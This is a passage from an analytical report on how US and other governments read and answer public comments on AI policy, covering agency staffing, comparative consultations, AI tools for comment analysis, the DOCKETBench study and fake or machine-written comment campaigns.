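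That division appears to be under strain. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20% of its staff, but she was still asking how many people had left BIS. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee that the previous administration had "rubber-stamped" licences for sensitive technology, so some of the extra time may reflect closer scrutiny.

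BIS asked Congress for 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of these, the engineers are the most likely to help assess a technical comment on a chip threshold.

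The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small staff that borrows many of its people from other agencies, received 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan. In April 2025 the White House announced that it had published the comments and linked to the files, but it did not summarize what people had asked for.

| Agency and docket | Comments | Capacity | What it published in return |
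|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office, AI and copyright | More than 10,000 | About 450 staff for all its work | Three-part report that cites comments |
| CAISI, AI agents | More than 80 substantive | $11 million for all its work in 2026 | Summary of the comments, then guidance |
| BIS, AI diffusion rule | 67 by 17 May 2025 | 218 staff in the licensing division | Decision to drop the rule, two days before comments closed |
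| OSTP, AI Action Plan | 10,068 | Small policy staff | The files, then a plan with no reply to commenters |

Workload doesn't explain these differences well. BIS received the fewest comments and made its decision before the comment period ended. The Copyright Office received about as many as OSTP and answered at length.

OSTP also had less to read than its comment total suggests. Only 755 of the comments came from organisations, and most of the others were very short. Five people spending an hour on each organisation's filing would have finished in about four weeks, and OSTP had more than four months between the deadline and the plan. The agencies' different tasks better explain how they handled comments. The Copyright Office set out to write a study for Congress, and the study's value depended on its reasoning, while OSTP had to produce a plan for a president who had already chosen its direction.

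### Consultations in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how the United States, Australia and Colombia consulted the public on AI. Aaronson and Moreno sorted respondents by how they described themselves, then read official documents for signs that the responses had changed anything.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | Draft roadmap for ethical AI | NTIA's questions on open-weight models |
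| Time allowed | About nine weeks in 2023 | About nine days in 2024 | About five weeks in 2024 |
| Replies | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
| From companies and trade associations | 30% | 25% | 12% |
| From universities, think tanks and research groups | 15% | 58% | 8% |

The low Colombian figure for individuals is partly a matter of labels, since the government's form asked people which sector they worked in.

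Colombia published its draft two days before it opened the consultation and did not attach it to the announcement. The final roadmap came out six days after comments closed. The ministry told the researchers that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used them, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked.

Australia did much more. It held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, which drew 549 participants, more than wrote in. Five months after the consultation closed, it published an interim response that addressed particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, as some respondents had urged.

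Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless gave all three governments the same rating, concluding that each had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been "responsive". Their evidence on timing and publicity is good and supports their view that Colombia gave people little chance to take part. The rating is weaker evidence because it rests on two researchers' reading of what governments chose to document. It can't distinguish a government that took good advice without documenting it from one that ignored the advice.

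In the American case, the researchers found that anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI, and NTIA then advised against restricting open weights. The comments may not have caused that advice, but it is hard to say that NTIA ignored those commenters.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For example, the share of Australian submissions from business and trade associations is 14.3% in the text, but the paper's count is 30 of 447, or 6.7%.

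The researchers want governments to publicise consultations widely, noting that less than 1% of each population replied. But 1% of Americans would be more than three million people. If that many replied, an agency without more readers or better tools would understand its docket less well than before.

### Software that reads comments

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. In the projects they cite, the Office of Head Start used language models on comments about a 2024 draft rule, and a national laboratory tested AI tools for comments on environmental reviews. Contractors also sell such software. Spangher and colleagues' sources for these uses date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so more agencies probably use AI this way now.

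A mistake in removing duplicates is fairly easy to catch, because an official can open a group and look at the letters. Sorting is unreliable if the categories are poor, which was the problem when the Harvard researchers counted trade associations as civil society. Summaries are the hardest to check, because an official who reads only the summary can't see what it omits.

Spangher and colleagues also built DOCKETBench, a test of how well language models represent the public. They gave five models the draft rules from 558 dockets, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with human comments. With a standard prompt, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one made by a human commenter. The models did much better at sounding like commenters, with 65% to 82% of their ways of arguing and writing matching those in human comments.

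The models' comments were also much milder than people's. Only 5% of GPT-5 mini's points opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30% of human points. Sixty percent of its arguments were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and almost none of its arguments drew on experience. The models' comments covered nearly the whole draft, while people concentrated on the provisions that mattered to them.

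The researchers then measured how often each model agreed with real commenters when both had addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, in up to 68% of cases, while GPT-5 agreed most with industry. Four, including GPT-5, agreed least with labour unions, in as few as 26% of cases. These percentages cover only shared points, so they don't measure how much of the comments the models reproduced. No more than a third of the models' points addressed anything a commenter had raised.

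Telling a model to write as a union representative changed its tone and stance but did little to bring its comments closer to unions' concerns. About three quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other dockets raised its share of matching points from 18% to 25%, more than any persona did, which suggests that the main problem was missing information.

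The researchers write that human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group. But their main table, which leaves out groups with fewer than ten comparisons, shows humans agreeing least with advocacy organisations. The human figure for unions therefore seems to rest on very few comparisons, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is a fault in the models.

DOCKETBench tests whether a model can predict what people will write from the draft rule alone, so its results don't measure how well a model summarises comments it has been given. Someone who couldn't have predicted a miner's objection to a ventilation rule could still summarise his letter accurately. Models also helped build the DOCKET dataset by labelling comments, and their labels mostly held up when people checked them. The newest model tested on DOCKETBench was GPT-5, from August 2025, which the team ran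 at a low reasoning setting.

The researchers still think the results should worry agencies. They argue that a tool that always turned 100,000 comments into procedural points would give officials only what a typical lawyer would have said. The suspicion is reasonable, because summarising means choosing what to leave out, and a model's tendencies could influence that choice. Testing it would require a docket that people had already read and coded in full, to check whether a model's summary dropped the unions' points more often than the companies'.

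### How Britain read 11,520 replies

After its copyright consultation closed, the British government promised that a person would read every reply and that officials would not use AI or other automated tools. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 policy officials and analysts to the job, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Readers recorded the themes in each reply, whether it was positive or negative, and more complicated ideas, such as support for a particular kind of licensing. Others checked that the readers were interpreting replies consistently. Because themes were coded across the whole set, officials could see which views the same people tended to hold. For example, people who wanted licensing often also wanted developers to disclose their training data. Many people who used campaigners' templates had added to them, which is a good reason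 to read such replies individually.

Each reader had about 144 replies. At an hour per reply, that is roughly four weeks of full-time work. The first percentages appeared almost ten months after the consultation closed and the full report after almost thirteen, so reading can't have caused most of the delay. The report set out each side's arguments on each subject and then gave the government's decision. It is closer to an American agency's explanation of a final rule than to anything OSTP published.

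This approach is expensive, and human readers also make mistakes. But it probably suited a consultation in which thousands of artists were complaining about AI, since many of them would have distrusted an AI-written summary.

### Campaigns, false names and machine-written letters

Mass campaigns are legitimate, and they can show an agency that many people care about a subject. The letters contain little guidance on how to write a rule, so officials can group them and answer their shared argument once.

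Comments filed under false identities are a separate problem. The New York attorney general's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign against the net neutrality rules that produced more than 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student who supported the rules used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names.

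Those comments mostly repeated or recombined stock text, which makes them fairly easy to group. Language models can avoid this by wording each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. He submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments on the proposal, and later told the agency and withdrew them. In his experiment, people did no better than chance at telling the machine-written comments from human ones.

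No comparable case is known in an AI docket. One would be hard to detect, because the DOCKETBench results suggest that models now imitate the form of a comment well even when they miss its substance. The House passed a bill in May 2024 on how agencies should manage such submissions, but it did not become law.

Using a model to write a comment isn't necessarily deceptive. A small charity that can't afford a lawyer may use a model to put a sound objection into regulatory language. The harm comes from false names, invented experiences or one person pretending to be thousands. An agency that tried to exclude all machine-assisted writing would probably lose comments like the charity's but still receive those from companies, whose lawyers can write without a model.

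People may eventually send AI agents to argue for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 6,000 simulated discussions in which agents representing different people divided a budget among AI safety priorities, and another model drafted the resulting policy. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers. The study did not use real dockets, and the people instructing the agents were simulated. But the drafting model in effect favoured longer messages, and an agency should test for the same bias before it lets software summarise its comments.

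### Who gains when officials are short of time?

There is a good argument that organised filers have an advantage. An official with two days to revise a definition has good reason to prefer a comment that supplies a replacement sentence, as the Software & Information Industry Association did for one line of the chip rules. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies take wording directly from a minority of comments. Professional commenters also make the kinds of arguments that agencies must address. Economic arguments made up 63% of industry's points, which suits the cost-benefit reviews that significant rules go through, and legal arguments made up 67% of law firms' points. Individuals' points ranged across the environment, health, fairness and other topics, which makes them harder to answer.

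The opposing argument is that when an agency has too few people to read the comments, officials are mostly freer to do what they already wanted. A large docket helps them look consultative whether or not anyone reads it. If the agency doesn't have to reply, it can ignore a company's well-drafted sentence as easily as an artist's complaint. On this view, thousands of comments cancel one another out, and officials can find support among them for almost any decision.

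Staff shortages can also hurt industry. If Warren is right about the backlog at BIS, American exporters lost sales while they waited for licences. A company that wants a rule repealed or clarified needs officials with time to write the new text, and BIS left its abandoned diffusion rule in the regulations for 18 months. Companies content with the existing rules can benefit from the same delay.

Both arguments seem right about different decisions. In the main AI dockets, officials had no strict duty to answer commenters, and they settled the biggest questions, such as whether to keep the diffusion rule or allow H200 chip sales to China, without needing a complete docket. Organised filers have a better chance of influencing the remaining details, where a tired official needs a number or a definition and has no strong view. More staff would therefore help most with those details, because officials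 would have time to check a company's figure or find the one engineer who disputed it, but would do little about decisions that officials make before the comments arrive.
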